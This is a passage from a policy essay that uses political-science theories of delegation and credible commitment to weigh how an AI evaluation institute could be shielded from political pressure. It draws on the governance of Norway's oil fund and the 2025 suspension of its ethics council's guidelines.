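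In 1989, the American political scientist Terry Moe argued that the group that wins control of the government can design an agency as it likes but does not own it, so its opponents may inherit the agency after the next election. Moe called this danger political uncertainty. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) lists the defences that Moe expected winners to use. They write detailed laws that leave little room for reinterpretation and staff the agency with professionals, who tend to guard their own autonomy. They also limit political oversight, put the agency in a friendly part of the government and give judges a larger role.

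Murray Horn reached a similar view in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995), arguing that legislators try to protect their policies from both administrators and future legislators. When an agency's staff make policies that its creators did not want, political scientists call it bureaucratic drift, a term that *A Race for the Regs* traces to Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 work. Shepsle contrasted it with coalitional drift, in which the staff remain faithful to the original bargain but a new majority with other aims takes over the legislature. Close supervision by politicians reduces bureaucratic drift but leaves the agency exposed to the next majority, while independence protects the agency from that majority but allows more bureaucratic drift.

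Insulation can also make an agency less competent. Moe wrote that political uncertainty leads winners to choose structures they "would never favor on technical grounds alone". The losers usually have enough votes to demand a say in the design, and they make it worse by seeking an agency that politicians can influence and opponents can delay. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of reading notes on Moe's essay, gives his example of the US workplace safety agency. Trade unions burdened it with awkward procedures meant to force it to act, and business obtained a fragmented structure that made action harder.

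De Figueiredo accepts Moe's mechanism but objects that Moe treats uncertainty as a constant. In de Figueiredo's model, chance decides which of two groups holds office, and each can dismantle or keep what the other built. If one group nearly always wins, only the weaker one insulates its programmes, since it may not hold office again. When elections are close, either both groups insulate their programmes or neither does. Close elections also make it easier for the groups to leave each other's programmes alone, provided both gain enough from doing so. This last result conflicts with the usual assumption that political instability is bad for agencies.

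### Can the government take the power back?

Both explanations assume that delegation lasts. The economist Bennett McCallum disputed this in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that delegation will "merely relocate" the inconsistency. In his view, a government that cannot commit itself to low inflation cannot commit itself to leaving the central bank alone either. As soon as the bank refuses to do something the government badly wants, the government is tempted again and can rewrite the bank's contract.

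The same article contains McCallum's more optimistic argument that a central bank need not give in to temptation, even without a binding commitment. Its officials understand the model as well as economists do, so they can decline to chase gains they know are illusory. Britain has so far relied on the same kind of good sense to protect its AI institute.

In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) answered the objection about relocation. They showed how political institutions can make rewriting a contract slower, less rewarding or impossible, and they gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. The bank's independence is part of an EU treaty, so a government that resents its interest rates cannot change the treaty without the consent of every other member state.

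The general version of this answer relies on veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change. A president, a second chamber and a coalition partner can all be veto players. If one party controls everything, McCallum is right, and the party can soon take back the power it gave away. If three players must agree, a finance minister who wants cheaper credit has to persuade two others, and one of them may like the bank's policy or want the minister to fail. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, find that such checks can make government promises more credible, but whether they do depends partly on who controls the agenda and whether the players have delegated the decision to an independent agency. In a related article, *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* (2003), they argue that central bank independence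 needs several veto players to work.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) argues that veto players do not necessarily freeze bad arrangements along with good ones. Players who deal with one another year after year can agree to adapt a policy without destroying it, so some countries may have both more credibility and more flexibility than others.

A second difficulty, for any body on an annual budget, is that veto players protect whatever happens when nobody agrees. A law stays in force when legislators can't agree to change it, but a temporary grant runs out unless they agree to renew it. The checks that make an American agency's founding statute hard to repeal therefore also make its budget hard to renew.

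According to de Figueiredo, Moe and Michael Caldwell concluded that insulating a body by statute hardly works in parliamentary countries, because one majority usually controls both the government and the legislature and can easily repeal its predecessor's laws. If they are right, an act of Parliament would do little to protect the British institute. But Britain, Sweden and New Zealand, all parliamentary countries, gave their central banks more independence. Unless those reforms were pointless, a law can discourage interference even where the government has the votes to change it, perhaps because a repeal takes months and happens in public.

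### Which explanation fits an AI evaluation body?

None of these scholars was writing about AI, so applying their models to an AI evaluation body is an analogy, though it fits well at first. A government would like people to trust its institute's reports, so that hospitals and banks know which models they can safely use, and it therefore promises candid findings. If the institute then discovers a serious flaw in a model that a minister has just bought for the health service, the government has a reason to break that promise.

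Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten has a serious flaw, that the tests always find it, and that ministers can have a bad report softened to read like a good one. If readers trust the institute to be candid, a clean report lowers their estimate of the risk from 10% to zero. That trust gives ministers a reason to soften bad reports. But if readers expect ministers to soften every bad report, a clean one leaves their estimate at 10%, even for the nine models in ten that are sound. As with inflation, being able to cheat leaves the government worse off, because people expect it to cheat and are not fooled.

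If an institute withholds only its bad reports, rather than softening them, people who know which models it has tested can infer the bad results from the missing reports. Stopping all reports hides more. The halt on CAISI's model reviews in June 2026 had some of this effect, whatever its purpose.

The analogy with central banks is weaker because everyone notices inflation, whereas a buried test result may never come out. Barro and Gordon's reputational penalty works only if people catch the government cheating, so reputation should protect an AI evaluation body less well than a currency. Formal independence may not make up for this. Keefer and Stasavage argue, in the working-paper version of *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments*, that independence does not solve the commitment problem when citizens are poorly informed. They compare it with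 a fixed exchange rate, which anyone can check on any day. The nearest equivalent for an institute might be a public list of the models it has tested and the date each report is due.

Some findings should stay secret because attackers could use them. The institute therefore needs a counterpart to Rogoff's central banker, a director who values candour more than ministers do but would still withhold such findings.

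The third weakness is the most serious. In the inflation model, the government needs the trust of the people who lose when it cheats. But most AI safety institutes need the cooperation of AI developers, who may be glad when a government suppresses an unfavourable report. A government could sincerely decide that discretion gets it better access to models than candour does. It would then have no promise of candour to break, so the theory of time inconsistency would not apply.

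Events in Washington give each explanation some support. The change of government in January 2025 gave the institute a new name and new priorities, as Moe would have predicted. His theory also suggests why the Biden administration left the institute without legal protection. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives when the administration founded it, so a protective law would have needed their votes. But a change of government cannot explain the halt of June 2026. The Trump administration had re-established the centre itself, and had proudly published its evaluation of DeepSeek only nine months earlier. The halt was either time inconsistency or a response to models that had become much more dangerous than the administration expected. Kydland and Prescott would not count an honest response to new information as inconsistency, and a good rule could have allowed for one by specifying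 in advance which details the centre should withhold. Without such a rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the administration was being inconsistent or responding to new information.

Britain's two main parties have so far behaved like de Figueiredo's cooperating rivals, but one change of governing party is very little evidence.

The explanations also lead to different designs. A government that fears its successors might think it enough to appoint a director it trusts for a long term. That does little to protect the institute from the government that appointed her, which may be the one facing an embarrassing report. Kydland and Prescott suggested requiring a delay before rule changes take effect, which could help in both cases. If new limits on publication took a year to apply, the report a minister wanted to stop would already be out.

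## How has Norway's fund kept its mandate through changes of government?

At the end of 2025, Norway's oil fund held 21,268 billion Norwegian kroner (NOK), according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), or about NOK 3.8 million for each resident. A finance minister could easily please voters by spending more of it before an election. Yet power has passed between Labour-led and centre-right governments four times since 2001, and all of them have left most of the money invested abroad under the central bank's management.

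Norway's fund has kept its mandate through changes of government without being very independent. Elected politicians decide how much risk the fund takes, what it may own and how much of it to spend, and they delegate only the execution.

### From parliament to the trading floor

The Storting, Norway's parliament, created the fund in 1990. The current law dates from 2005 and is available in English as the Norwegian Government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020). The state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund, and the money must stay outside Norway. It may leave the fund only for the central government's budget, and only when the Storting votes for the transfer. With narrow exceptions, the Act also forbids the government to borrow for budget spending while the fund has money in it. A minister therefore can't use debt to hide the cost of pre-election spending,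 because the deficit appears as a withdrawal that the Storting has to approve.

Legally the fund is only an account, with no rights of its own and no power to sue. The Act makes the Ministry of Finance the fund's manager and lets it write the detailed rules. The ministry must also evaluate the management regularly and report to the Storting, which it does in a white paper each spring.

The white papers go further than the Act requires. The ministry uses them to propose changes to the fund's risk or its ethical rules, and the Storting endorses the important ones before they take effect, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025). The ministry waits for this endorsement by custom, as the Act does not require it to.

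A minor change in 2025 shows the usual pace of change. The ministry had tried since 2021 to reduce the number of small companies in the share index the fund follows, but the number kept growing. In its April 2025 white paper, it proposed removing small companies in emerging markets, which would cut the number of companies in the index by about 22% and its market value by less than 1%. Norges Bank, the central bank, had supplied the risk analysis. The ministry promised to plan the transition with the bank and report to the Storting afterwards.

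The ministry passes its decisions to the bank in a management mandate, *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2010). The main part of the mandate is the benchmark, an index of thousands of shares (70%) and bonds (30%) against which the ministry measures the bank's results. The bank may depart slightly from the benchmark, as long as the expected difference in yearly returns has a standard deviation of no more than 1.25 percentage points. This means the fund's return should be within 1.25 points of the benchmark's in roughly two years out of three. The bank recovers its costs from the fund, up to a ceiling the ministry sets each year.

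The Ministry of Finance can amend the mandate on its own, and it often does. Its *Management mandate for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017) lists 16 amendments between December 2010 and June 2017. The bank has a right to comment before any significant change and to receive reasonable notice before the change takes effect, which is a mild version of the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended. Reasonable notice can be short, however. In November 2025 the ministry replaced the fund's ethical guidelines with temporary ones three days after the Storting asked for a review.

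Norges Bank's executive board adds further limits and delegates daily management to the chief executive of its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). Under NBIM's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, the ministry's mandate prevails over any conflicting instructions from the board. The ministry's mandate requires the bank to decide independently of the ministry which shares to buy and how to vote at company meetings. But the ministry wrote that requirement, so a minister could in principle delete it after hearing the bank's comments.

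The fund has less protection from government than interest rate decisions do. The Central Bank Act forbids the government to instruct Norges Bank except in extraordinary circumstances, and even then the whole cabinet must decide and must notify the Storting. This rule covers only the bank's central banking activities, which do not include managing the fund.

### How much the politicians' choices matter

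In the 2026 white paper, the ministry attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. That leaves roughly NOK 640 billion from Norges Bank's own investment decisions. Trond Døskeland and Andre Wattø Sjuve, two Norwegian academics who reviewed the bank's work for the ministry, put this contribution at just over NOK 600 billion for 1998 to 2024, or more than NOK 400 billion after costs.

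The ministry is partly praising itself when it concludes that political decisions were instrumental in building Norway's wealth. The money paid in came from oil and gas, and the benchmark's return came from the world's markets. The 97% figure does not separate either of these from the skill of the politicians who chose to hold so many shares. But it does show that a different political choice could easily have had a larger effect than anything the bank did. In 2025 the fund returned 15.1%, and the bank's own decisions reduced that return by 0.28 percentage points.

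The benchmark also makes it easier to assign blame. If markets crash, the bank can point out that the Storting endorsed the risk, whereas bad investing by the bank shows up as a return below the benchmark, which the Storting can see. An AI safety institute has no comparable benchmark, because there are no published correct answers to check its model evaluations against.

### Appointments and terms

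The Central Bank Act divides the appointments among the government, the bank and the Storting. The King in Council formally makes the government's appointments, but in practice the cabinet does.

| Post | Who appoints | Term | Limit | Named in the rule on dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor and two deputy governors | Government | Six years | One extension of up to six years | Yes |
| Six external members of the executive board | Government | Four years | Twelve years in total | No |
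| Chief executive of the fund | Executive board | Five years | One extension of up to five years | No |
| Fifteen members of the Supervisory Council | Storting | Four years | Eight years in total | No |

The government can dismiss a governor only for lasting illness, gross misjudgement, serious or repeated neglect of duty, or conduct that makes the person unfit for office. A disagreement over policy is not enough. The same rule protects the outside experts on the committee that sets interest rates, but not the external members who hold six of the nine seats on the executive board, which is responsible for the fund. The rest of the Act also protects monetary policy more closely than the fund.

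The Supervisory Council oversees the bank from within on the Storting's behalf. It may see any of the bank's documents, approves the budget and reports to the Storting at least once a year. It checks whether the bank follows the rules, but it may not question the board's judgement.

The law bars serving ministers, members of the Storting and their close associates from the executive board, but not former ones. The Labour-led government that took office in 2021 chose Jens Stoltenberg, a former Labour prime minister who was then running NATO, as the next governor, and so as chair of the board (European Pensions, *Jens Stoltenberg appointed as governor of Norges Bank*). He never took the job, because NATO kept him on after Russia invaded Ukraine. The government turned to the acting governor, Ida Wolden Bache, who had applied for the post in the autumn of 2021 (Norges Bank, *Ida Wolden Bache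 will accept an appointment as Governor*, 2022). Nobody can know whether Stoltenberg would have favoured his old party, but under the rules, preventing that would have depended on his own restraint.

### A spending limit with no law behind it

The Fund Act sets no percentage limit on withdrawals, but under a fiscal guideline governments should over time spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. If the fund earns 3% a year after inflation and the government withdraws 3%, the fund's purchasing power stays the same. Stoltenberg's first government introduced the guideline in 2001 with an expected return of 4%. AmCham Norway's *Norway Oil Fund Sticks to Targets after Stellar 2010* (2011) reported that the fund's head still thought 4% a sensible target despite low bond yields. A centre-right government lowered the figure to 3% in 2017.

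For a fund of NOK 21,300 billion, 3% is NOK 639 billion a year, about as much as Norges Bank's investment decisions have added in total since 1998. The old 4% figure would allow NOK 852 billion a year.

If a government withdrew the full NOK 639 billion and markets then fell by a quarter, the fund would be worth NOK 15,975 billion and the same withdrawal would be 4% of it. The government would have to cut spending sharply or exceed the guideline. The ministry therefore advises staying well below 3% in normal years. A withdrawal of 2.5% would be about NOK 533 billion, or 3.3% of the fund after the same fall. The guideline applies over time rather than to each year, so a government may exceed it in a deep recession.

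A majority in the Storting could legally vote to withdraw 6% of the fund, or NOK 1,278 billion. The strongest evidence that the guideline nevertheless restrains politicians comes from 2017, when Finance Minister Siv Jensen tightened it, reducing the amount it allowed her and her successors to spend. She led the Progress Party, which had long campaigned to spend more of the oil money.

The guideline has also been fairly easy to keep. The fund grew by NOK 1,526 billion in 2025, which raised the 3% limit by about NOK 46 billion. Transfers from the fund will finance an estimated 27% of the 2026 budget, up from 24% the year before. The state still paid NOK 327 billion more into the fund in 2025 than it took out, because oil and gas income was high. No Norwegian government has yet had to keep the guideline through a long decline in both oil income and share prices.

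### The proposal to move the fund

In June 2017 an official commission recommended moving the fund from Norges Bank to a separate body with its own board. The commission's chair, Svein Gjedrem, was a former governor of the bank. In the commission's press release, *The Government Pension Fund Global should be managed by a separate statutory entity* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2017), he argued that central banking and investment were different kinds of work and that both had become more demanding. The government would appoint the new board, and the Ministry of Finance would continue to write the fund's mandate.

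Gjedrem also said the main danger was that a separation could compromise the rest of the fund's framework. The commission warned against using the fund for foreign, business, regional or environmental policy, and said it must not become "a government budget number two".

Norges Bank wanted to keep the fund. Its board conceded that a split might make sense if the manager took on more unlisted investments and more responsibility for strategy and ethical judgements, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Norway's central bank seeks to keep management*. The public consultation produced no agreement. In October 2018, sixteen months after the proposal, the government decided against a split. In *The Norwegian Government recommends that the asset management of the Government Pension Fund Global remains in Norges Bank* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2018), Jensen cited the bank's record and the trust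 in it, and called broad agreement on the fund's organisation essential. The government addressed part of the commission's concern by moving interest rate decisions to a new committee, which left the executive board more time for the fund.

Ministers thus passed up a chance to create a new board of their own choosing, although they already appointed the existing one and nobody was proposing to raid the fund. The episode is more useful as an example of how Norway changes such rules. When the Storting passed the new Central Bank Act in 2019, it also added to the Fund Act the aim of the highest possible return at acceptable risk, the requirement to invest abroad and the ministry's duty to report. The fund already invested abroad, and the ministry already reported, before the Fund Act required either.

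### The Tangen appointment

A harder test came on March 24, 2020, when the executive board chose Nicolai Tangen, the founder of the London hedge fund AKO Capital, as the fund's next chief executive. He was not on the list of applicants that the bank had published a month earlier. He planned to keep his 43% stake in AKO in a blind trust, according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Norway Finance Minister Meets with Norges Bank Governor to Discuss CEO Pick* (2020), and to give the dividends to charity while in office. The AKO funds were legally based in Ireland and the Cayman Islands, which was awkward for a state fund that presses companies to be open about tax.

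The bank's leaders did not mention the appointment at the Supervisory Council's ordinary meeting the day after the board's decision. The council then spent seven weeks questioning the board in letters and extra meetings. It wanted the bank to eliminate the risk of a conflict of interest, while the board thought it only had to put sufficient distance between Tangen and his money. The board admitted that it could not find out who else had invested in the AKO funds, because that information was confidential. On June 11 the council took its objections to the Storting in *Ansettelse av ny daglig leder av Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM)* (Norges Bank's Supervisory Council, 2020). According to a left-wing member's motion, *Representantforslag fra stortingsrepresentant Bjørnar Moxnes om ansettelsen av leder for Oljefondet* (Moxnes, 2020), the council had never before written to the Storting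 outside its regular reporting.

Norges Bank (2020) replied that it had found nothing in Tangen's affairs that conflicted with the fund's tax principles. AKO Capital was a British firm under British regulation, and Tangen had always paid British tax on his income from it. At a parliamentary hearing on August 10, the council insisted that the safeguards still fell short (Stortinget's *Åpen høring i finanskomiteen mandag den 10. aug* (2020)). The governor, Øystein Olsen, conceded that he had not told the finance minister that Tangen would remain an owner of AKO. One council member publicly disputed the council leader's claim that the bank had broken the law, as NewsInEnglish.no's *Critics rail against new Oil Fund boss* reported.

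It was unclear whether the minister could intervene. The finance ministry thought he had no say in the board's decisions. Hans Petter Graver, a law professor, told the news service E24 that the ministry could instruct the bank, and other professors pointed out that managing the fund was not central banking. The Justice Ministry's lawyers came closer to the professors' view, concluding that the government could presumably issue general instructions, under certain conditions, even if these affected a particular appointment.

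The Progress Party, by then out of government, joined the critics on August 19 and gave them a majority, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). Two days later the Storting's finance committee concluded that the chief executive could not hold interests that created or appeared to create a conflict. Tangen had ruled out giving up his stake, but on August 24 he agreed to transfer it permanently to a charitable foundation and to move his other fund investments into bank deposits. Norges Bank's *Appointment and assumption of office of NBIM CEO* (2020) sets out the terms. He started work on September 1, as planned.

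The board kept its candidate and the Storting got its condition, without the minister issuing an instruction. Politicians put pressure on an appointment that the law leaves to the bank, but the pressure concerned a real conflict of interest and did not affect any investment. The public could also judge the dispute for itself, because it had the contract, the letters between the council and the board, and the minutes of the meetings. When Collin Burns lost the leadership of the American AI institute after four days in 2026, outsiders had two conflicting accounts and no documents.

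### Law, agreement or openness?

Legal form is the weakest of the usual explanations for the fund's durability. The spending guideline has lasted for 25 years without legal force. Several of the Act's main provisions turned existing practice into law, so they can't have caused that practice. The ban on borrowing and the requirement for a vote on withdrawals probably protect the fund more, because they stop a government from spending it quietly. But both are ordinary law, which the Storting could amend.

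Agreement between the parties is a better-supported explanation. The Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2021* (2021), from a Conservative-led government, describes the same division of work as the white papers of its Labour-led successor. Most Norwegian governments also lack a parliamentary majority, so a minister who wanted looser rules would usually have to persuade a rival party, much as the theory of veto players predicts. But agreement is hard to measure separately from the stable mandate it is supposed to explain. The parties may agree because the rules work, or because a growing fund has let them spend more each year without conflict.

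The third candidate is openness. The bank must publish half-yearly accounts within two months and annual ones within three, along with the board's rules. Anyone can then check a withdrawal against the guideline, as Barro and Gordon's reputational penalty requires. But openness also attracts pressure. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Bache (2026) told the finance committee that the war in Gaza had set off a debate about the fund's investments in the summer of 2025, and that critics had faulted the bank's handling of it. A less transparent fund might have avoided that debate.

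We cannot rank these explanations with much confidence from one country's history, because all three have been present for most of the fund's life. The most useful comparison is between Norway's spending guideline and its ethical guidelines, which were both public and both outside the Fund Act. The spending guideline is still in force, while the ministry suspended the ethical guidelines soon after a majority in the Storting wanted them reviewed. This suggests that agreement is the main support, although the ethical guidelines had also caused far more trouble abroad.

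A long fall in the fund's value would be a better test of the parties' agreement. The amount allowed under the 3% limit would shrink each year, while the law would still permit larger withdrawals. Only that agreement could prevent a breach, though the accounts would show one if it happened.

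## What happened when the advice of Norway's ethics council became costly?

The ethical guidelines for Norway's sovereign wealth fund relied on the Council on Ethics, a small body that investigated the fund's companies and advised Norges Bank which ones to sell. For two decades the advice was fairly easy to follow. In 2025 it threatened to reach the largest American technology companies, and in November a Labour government and a majority of the Storting suspended the guidelines. Labour had governed since 2021, so the suspension did not follow a change of government.

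### How the Council worked

The government created the Council by royal decree on November 19, 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Council on Ethics*. Its five members serve four-year terms. Norges Bank nominates them, and the ministry appoints them and sets both their pay and the Council's budget. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* lists a former head of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro as chair, alongside a lawyer from the oil company Equinor, an ecologist, a former deputy governor of Norges Bank and a specialist in the law of war. The Council had nine staff and a budget of NOK 20.3 million a year, about a millionth of the fund's value.

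The Council's product criteria barred the fund from owning producers of tobacco, recreational cannabis or weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, such as cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. A separate criterion covers mining and power companies that depend heavily on coal. The rest concern conduct, including serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption and violations of people's rights in war. In conduct cases the Council asked whether there was an "unacceptable risk" that a company was contributing to or responsible for the harm. Past offences were not enough, so a company that had reformed could stay in the fund or return to it.

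A conduct case might start with a news report, a tip from a campaign group or the Council's own survey of a risky industry. The Council's staff wrote to the company with questions and sometimes hired consultants to interview its workers. If the Council was inclined to recommend exclusion, it sent the company a draft for comment. The Council then gave its recommendation to Norges Bank, which could exclude the company, place it under observation for a few years, or keep the shares and press the management to change. The Council published its recommendation and the bank published its decision.

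Until the end of 2014, the Ministry of Finance made the final decision on which companies to exclude. The ministry then adopted new guidelines that gave this decision to Norges Bank. The minister could truthfully tell foreign governments that complained that he did not choose the companies, but he still set the criteria for exclusion and could change them without a new law.

### Eleven years of advice

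Norway's Council on Ethics assessed more than 1,000 cases between 2015 and 2025 and was in touch with about 60 companies a year, according to its publication *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*.

| Outcome, 2015–2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Excluded on the Council's recommendation | 88 |
| Placed under observation | 23 |
| Kept, with Norges Bank pressing for change | 10 |
| Exclusion later revoked | 20 |
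| Observation later ended | 12 |
| Excluded over coal by Norges Bank, without the Council | 65 |

Norges Bank usually followed the Council's advice. It took a milder step than the Council wanted in 17 of roughly 120 decisions, or about one in seven. It put seven companies that the Council had wanted to exclude under observation, and it kept its shares in another ten while pressing them to change, an option that the Council had no power to recommend.

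All this affected a small part of the fund. At the end of 2025, the list of companies excluded on the Council's advice had 115 names, while the fund owned shares in about 7,200 companies. None of the 115 was nearly as large as Microsoft. The Council thought its guidelines had generally worked well in protecting "the ethical considerations on which there has been political consensus".

But more and more of its work concerned wars, where consensus was harder to reach. Companies linked to Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan and Ukraine accounted for almost a quarter of the decisions to exclude a company or put it under observation. The Council took on 102 new cases in 2023 and 261 in 2025, while its staff stayed at nine.

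### Gaza, Caterpillar and Washington

In early August 2025, Norwegians learned that the fund held shares in Israeli companies involved in the war in Gaza. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that Norges Bank began selling within a week. The bank used its ordinary freedom to trade and did not wait for the Council. On August 18, the Council promised the ministry that it would look again at companies linked to the conflict.

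The Council had long regarded Israeli settlements in the West Bank as a breach of international law. In 2025 it recommended excluding five Israeli banks that help finance settlement construction, and an American company whose bulldozers, modified for military use, were used in the widespread and illegal destruction of Palestinian property. The annual report does not name the company, but GMT8 Press' *Norway* (2025) identifies it as Caterpillar. Norges Bank sold the shares, and GMT8 Press reported that this angered several Republican members of the US Congress.

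Caterpillar had supplied the machines through the US authorities. Norges Bank was therefore judging, at least implicitly, American military aid as well as one manufacturer's customers, which was much more delicate than excluding a tobacco company.

The Council was more restrained than its critics on either side suggested. It examined companies that sold weapons used in Gaza and recommended excluding none of them under the criterion on arms sales. Several suppliers were already excluded, and the Council found that the other deliveries had ended or fell outside the criterion. It also declined to copy campaigners' lists of companies active in the West Bank, because many include companies whose links there are weak or in the past.

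Norway had a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* reports that over half of the fund's investments are in the United States, and that Norges Bank's governor warned in early 2026 that some practices might raise confidence in the fund at home "while weakening its position and investment opportunities abroad". A panel of three experts had listed measures a hostile government might take, including higher taxes, regulatory interference and confiscation. In its 2026 white paper, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance saw a risk that other countries would take the fund for an expression of Norwegian foreign policy.

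None of this proves that American pressure caused the suspension. The main reason ministers gave was what might happen to the fund's technology shares.

### The prospect of selling Microsoft

Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg spoke to the Storting about the fund on October 23. In a later speech, recorded in Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2025), the official record of debates, the Conservative Henrik Asheim said Stoltenberg had disclosed that the Council was examining whether several of the world's largest companies had breached the guidelines. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) names Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as companies whose shares the fund might have to sell.

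Stoltenberg reportedly said that the Caterpillar advice could set a precedent, which helps to explain the worry. If a company contributes to abuses when an army modifies its bulldozers, a company may also contribute by providing the cloud service on which an army runs its operations. The Council would still have had to show a close link between the product and the abuse. When it assesses contributions to a war, it considers how important the product is to the abuse, whether deliveries are regular and whether the company has adapted the product to the conflict. A close link would probably be harder to show for a standard office program than for a surveillance system built for one customer.

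Asheim told the Storting that the seven largest companies made up 16% of the fund's share index. Since about 70% of the fund is in shares, they would be roughly 11% of the whole fund, or NOK 2,400 billion. This is close to the $230 billion of technology shares that Stoltenberg later said he wanted to avoid selling. Asheim added that the fund would have been worth NOK 1,140 billion less if it had not owned shares in the seven companies over the previous five years.

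The NOK 1,140 billion is what those shares happened to earn in five exceptional years, so it is a poor guide to what selling them would cost in future. If the seven companies beat the rest of the index by 10 percentage points in a year, a fund that had moved its money from them into the other shares would earn about 1.1 points, or NOK 240 billion, less than if it had kept them. If the seven trailed by 10 points, it would earn NOK 240 billion more. Selling would make the fund less diversified and its results less predictable, but nobody could know in advance whether it would reduce its returns.

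The sale was also far from certain. The Council had not recommended excluding these companies, and it drops most cases without making a recommendation. Even when the Council did recommend exclusion, Norges Bank could choose a milder step in conduct cases.

Asheim and the Council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, also disagreed about who had changed the rules. Asheim thought the problem arose partly because the Council was using a somewhat lower threshold than before, against the Storting's intention. This would be a case of what Shepsle calls bureaucratic drift. Brandtzæg wrote in the Council on Ethics' annual report that it had followed the wording of the guidelines and expert guidance that the Storting had ratified. If Brandtzæg was right, the change came from the politicians rather than the Council.

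The history mostly supports Brandtzæg. The first expert committee on the guidelines thought an investor was complicit only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and systematically or causally connected to the company's business. A second committee, appointed in 2020, recommended a slightly broader reading that included harm in a company's supply chain and allowed a looser link when the abuse was especially serious and foreseeable. The ministry changed the guidelines accordingly in 2021, with broad support in the Storting. These changes do not settle how far the Council should have taken the broader reading, and Brandtzæg agreed that a new review was justified.

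### Fifteen days

Labour's Frode Jacobsen brought four motions to the Storting on November 4. One asked the government to review the ethical rules, and two others reaffirmed that the fund should stay broad and global and that Norway should meet its obligations under international law. The remaining motion asked the government to have the Council hold back its recommendations, and Norges Bank make no decisions under the guidelines, until a new framework was ready. Jacobsen argued that Norway could not risk decisions that changed the fund's character while its rules were under review.

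The Conservatives backed all four motions but complained that Norway was now managing one of the world's largest funds through emergency resolutions. They had asked for a review in June, but the government had thought it was too early. The Progress Party's speaker called the motions good and said the fund was not a campaign organisation.

When the Socialist Left Party asked for a clean-up of the fund's Israeli holdings, ministers told it not to politicise the fund. In the debate, the party's leader, Kirsti Bergstø, asked whether it was not also political to prevent sales, shield technology companies and weaken the Council. Labour answered that neither the Storting nor the finance minister should pick the fund's companies. But Bergstø had a point, because Labour had proposed the suspension with a small group of companies in mind.

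The Storting voted 85 to 17 for the change. Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reported that Labour relied on the conservative opposition to win and voted against the smaller parties it normally works with. The ministry probably did not need the vote because, as Asheim pointed out, the government sets the guidelines and may change them once it has informed the Storting. By asking for a vote anyway, Labour had to defend the suspension in public and find a majority for it.

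The ministry still moved very fast. In 2021 it had changed the guidelines after an expert committee had studied them. On November 7, 2025, 15 days after Stoltenberg's speech, it replaced them without waiting for such a study and appointed the committee the same day.

### What stopped and what continued

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) is the English text of the temporary rules, which the ministry explained to the Council and Norges Bank in a letter, *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025). The rules kept every product and conduct criterion, with the same numbering, but changed what the Council and the bank could do with them.

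| Activity | Until November 7, 2025 | Under the interim guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the fund's companies | Council | Continues, with the same criteria |
| Advice to exclude or observe a company | Council, published | Stopped |
| Decisions to exclude or observe a company | Norges Bank, published | Stopped |
| Findings about a company | Public, in the recommendation | Private, in a "risk assessment" for Norges Bank |
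| Company's right to comment on a draft recommendation | Yes, in conduct cases | Removed |
| Lifting an earlier exclusion or observation | Council advises, Norges Bank decides, both publish | Continues |
| Talking to companies, voting and ordinary share sales | Norges Bank | Continues |

The Council says it will send a risk assessment only when it would previously have recommended exclusion or observation. Its investigations are therefore much the same as before, but the public no longer sees the results. It sent one assessment in December 2025, about a company with ties to settlements in the West Bank. Norges Bank may have questioned the company, sold the shares or done nothing.

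The suspension covered every criterion, although the alarm was about one kind of case. The Council made 19 recommendations in 2025, and the outcomes of eight are public. Those still awaiting a decision on November 7 became private information for the bank. They included the cases of three companies that the Council wanted to exclude for failing to clean up mining pollution, which had nothing to do with Israel or technology.

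Under the interim rules, Norges Bank can still take companies off the exclusion list but cannot add any.

The ministry repealed the old guidelines, though newspapers and politicians have generally called this a pause. The interim guidelines have no end date and will apply until there is a new framework. If the parties fail to agree on one, the Council's findings will stay private.

Cecilie Hellestveit, the Council's specialist in the law of war, left on November 10. Nine months after the suspension, she said Norway had lost power as a driving force for ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*). Her claim is plausible, because other investors cannot follow advice they never see. But she had been a member of the body that lost its power, and there is little evidence yet of how other investors have reacted.

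### Protections that nobody had to breach

The Council had several of the defences that people recommend for independent bodies. Its members had fixed terms and relevant expertise, and another institution nominated them. The ministry could still silence it without dismissing a member or cutting its budget. The interim guidelines keep a clause under which the Council works "independently and autonomously", but they give it a different job.

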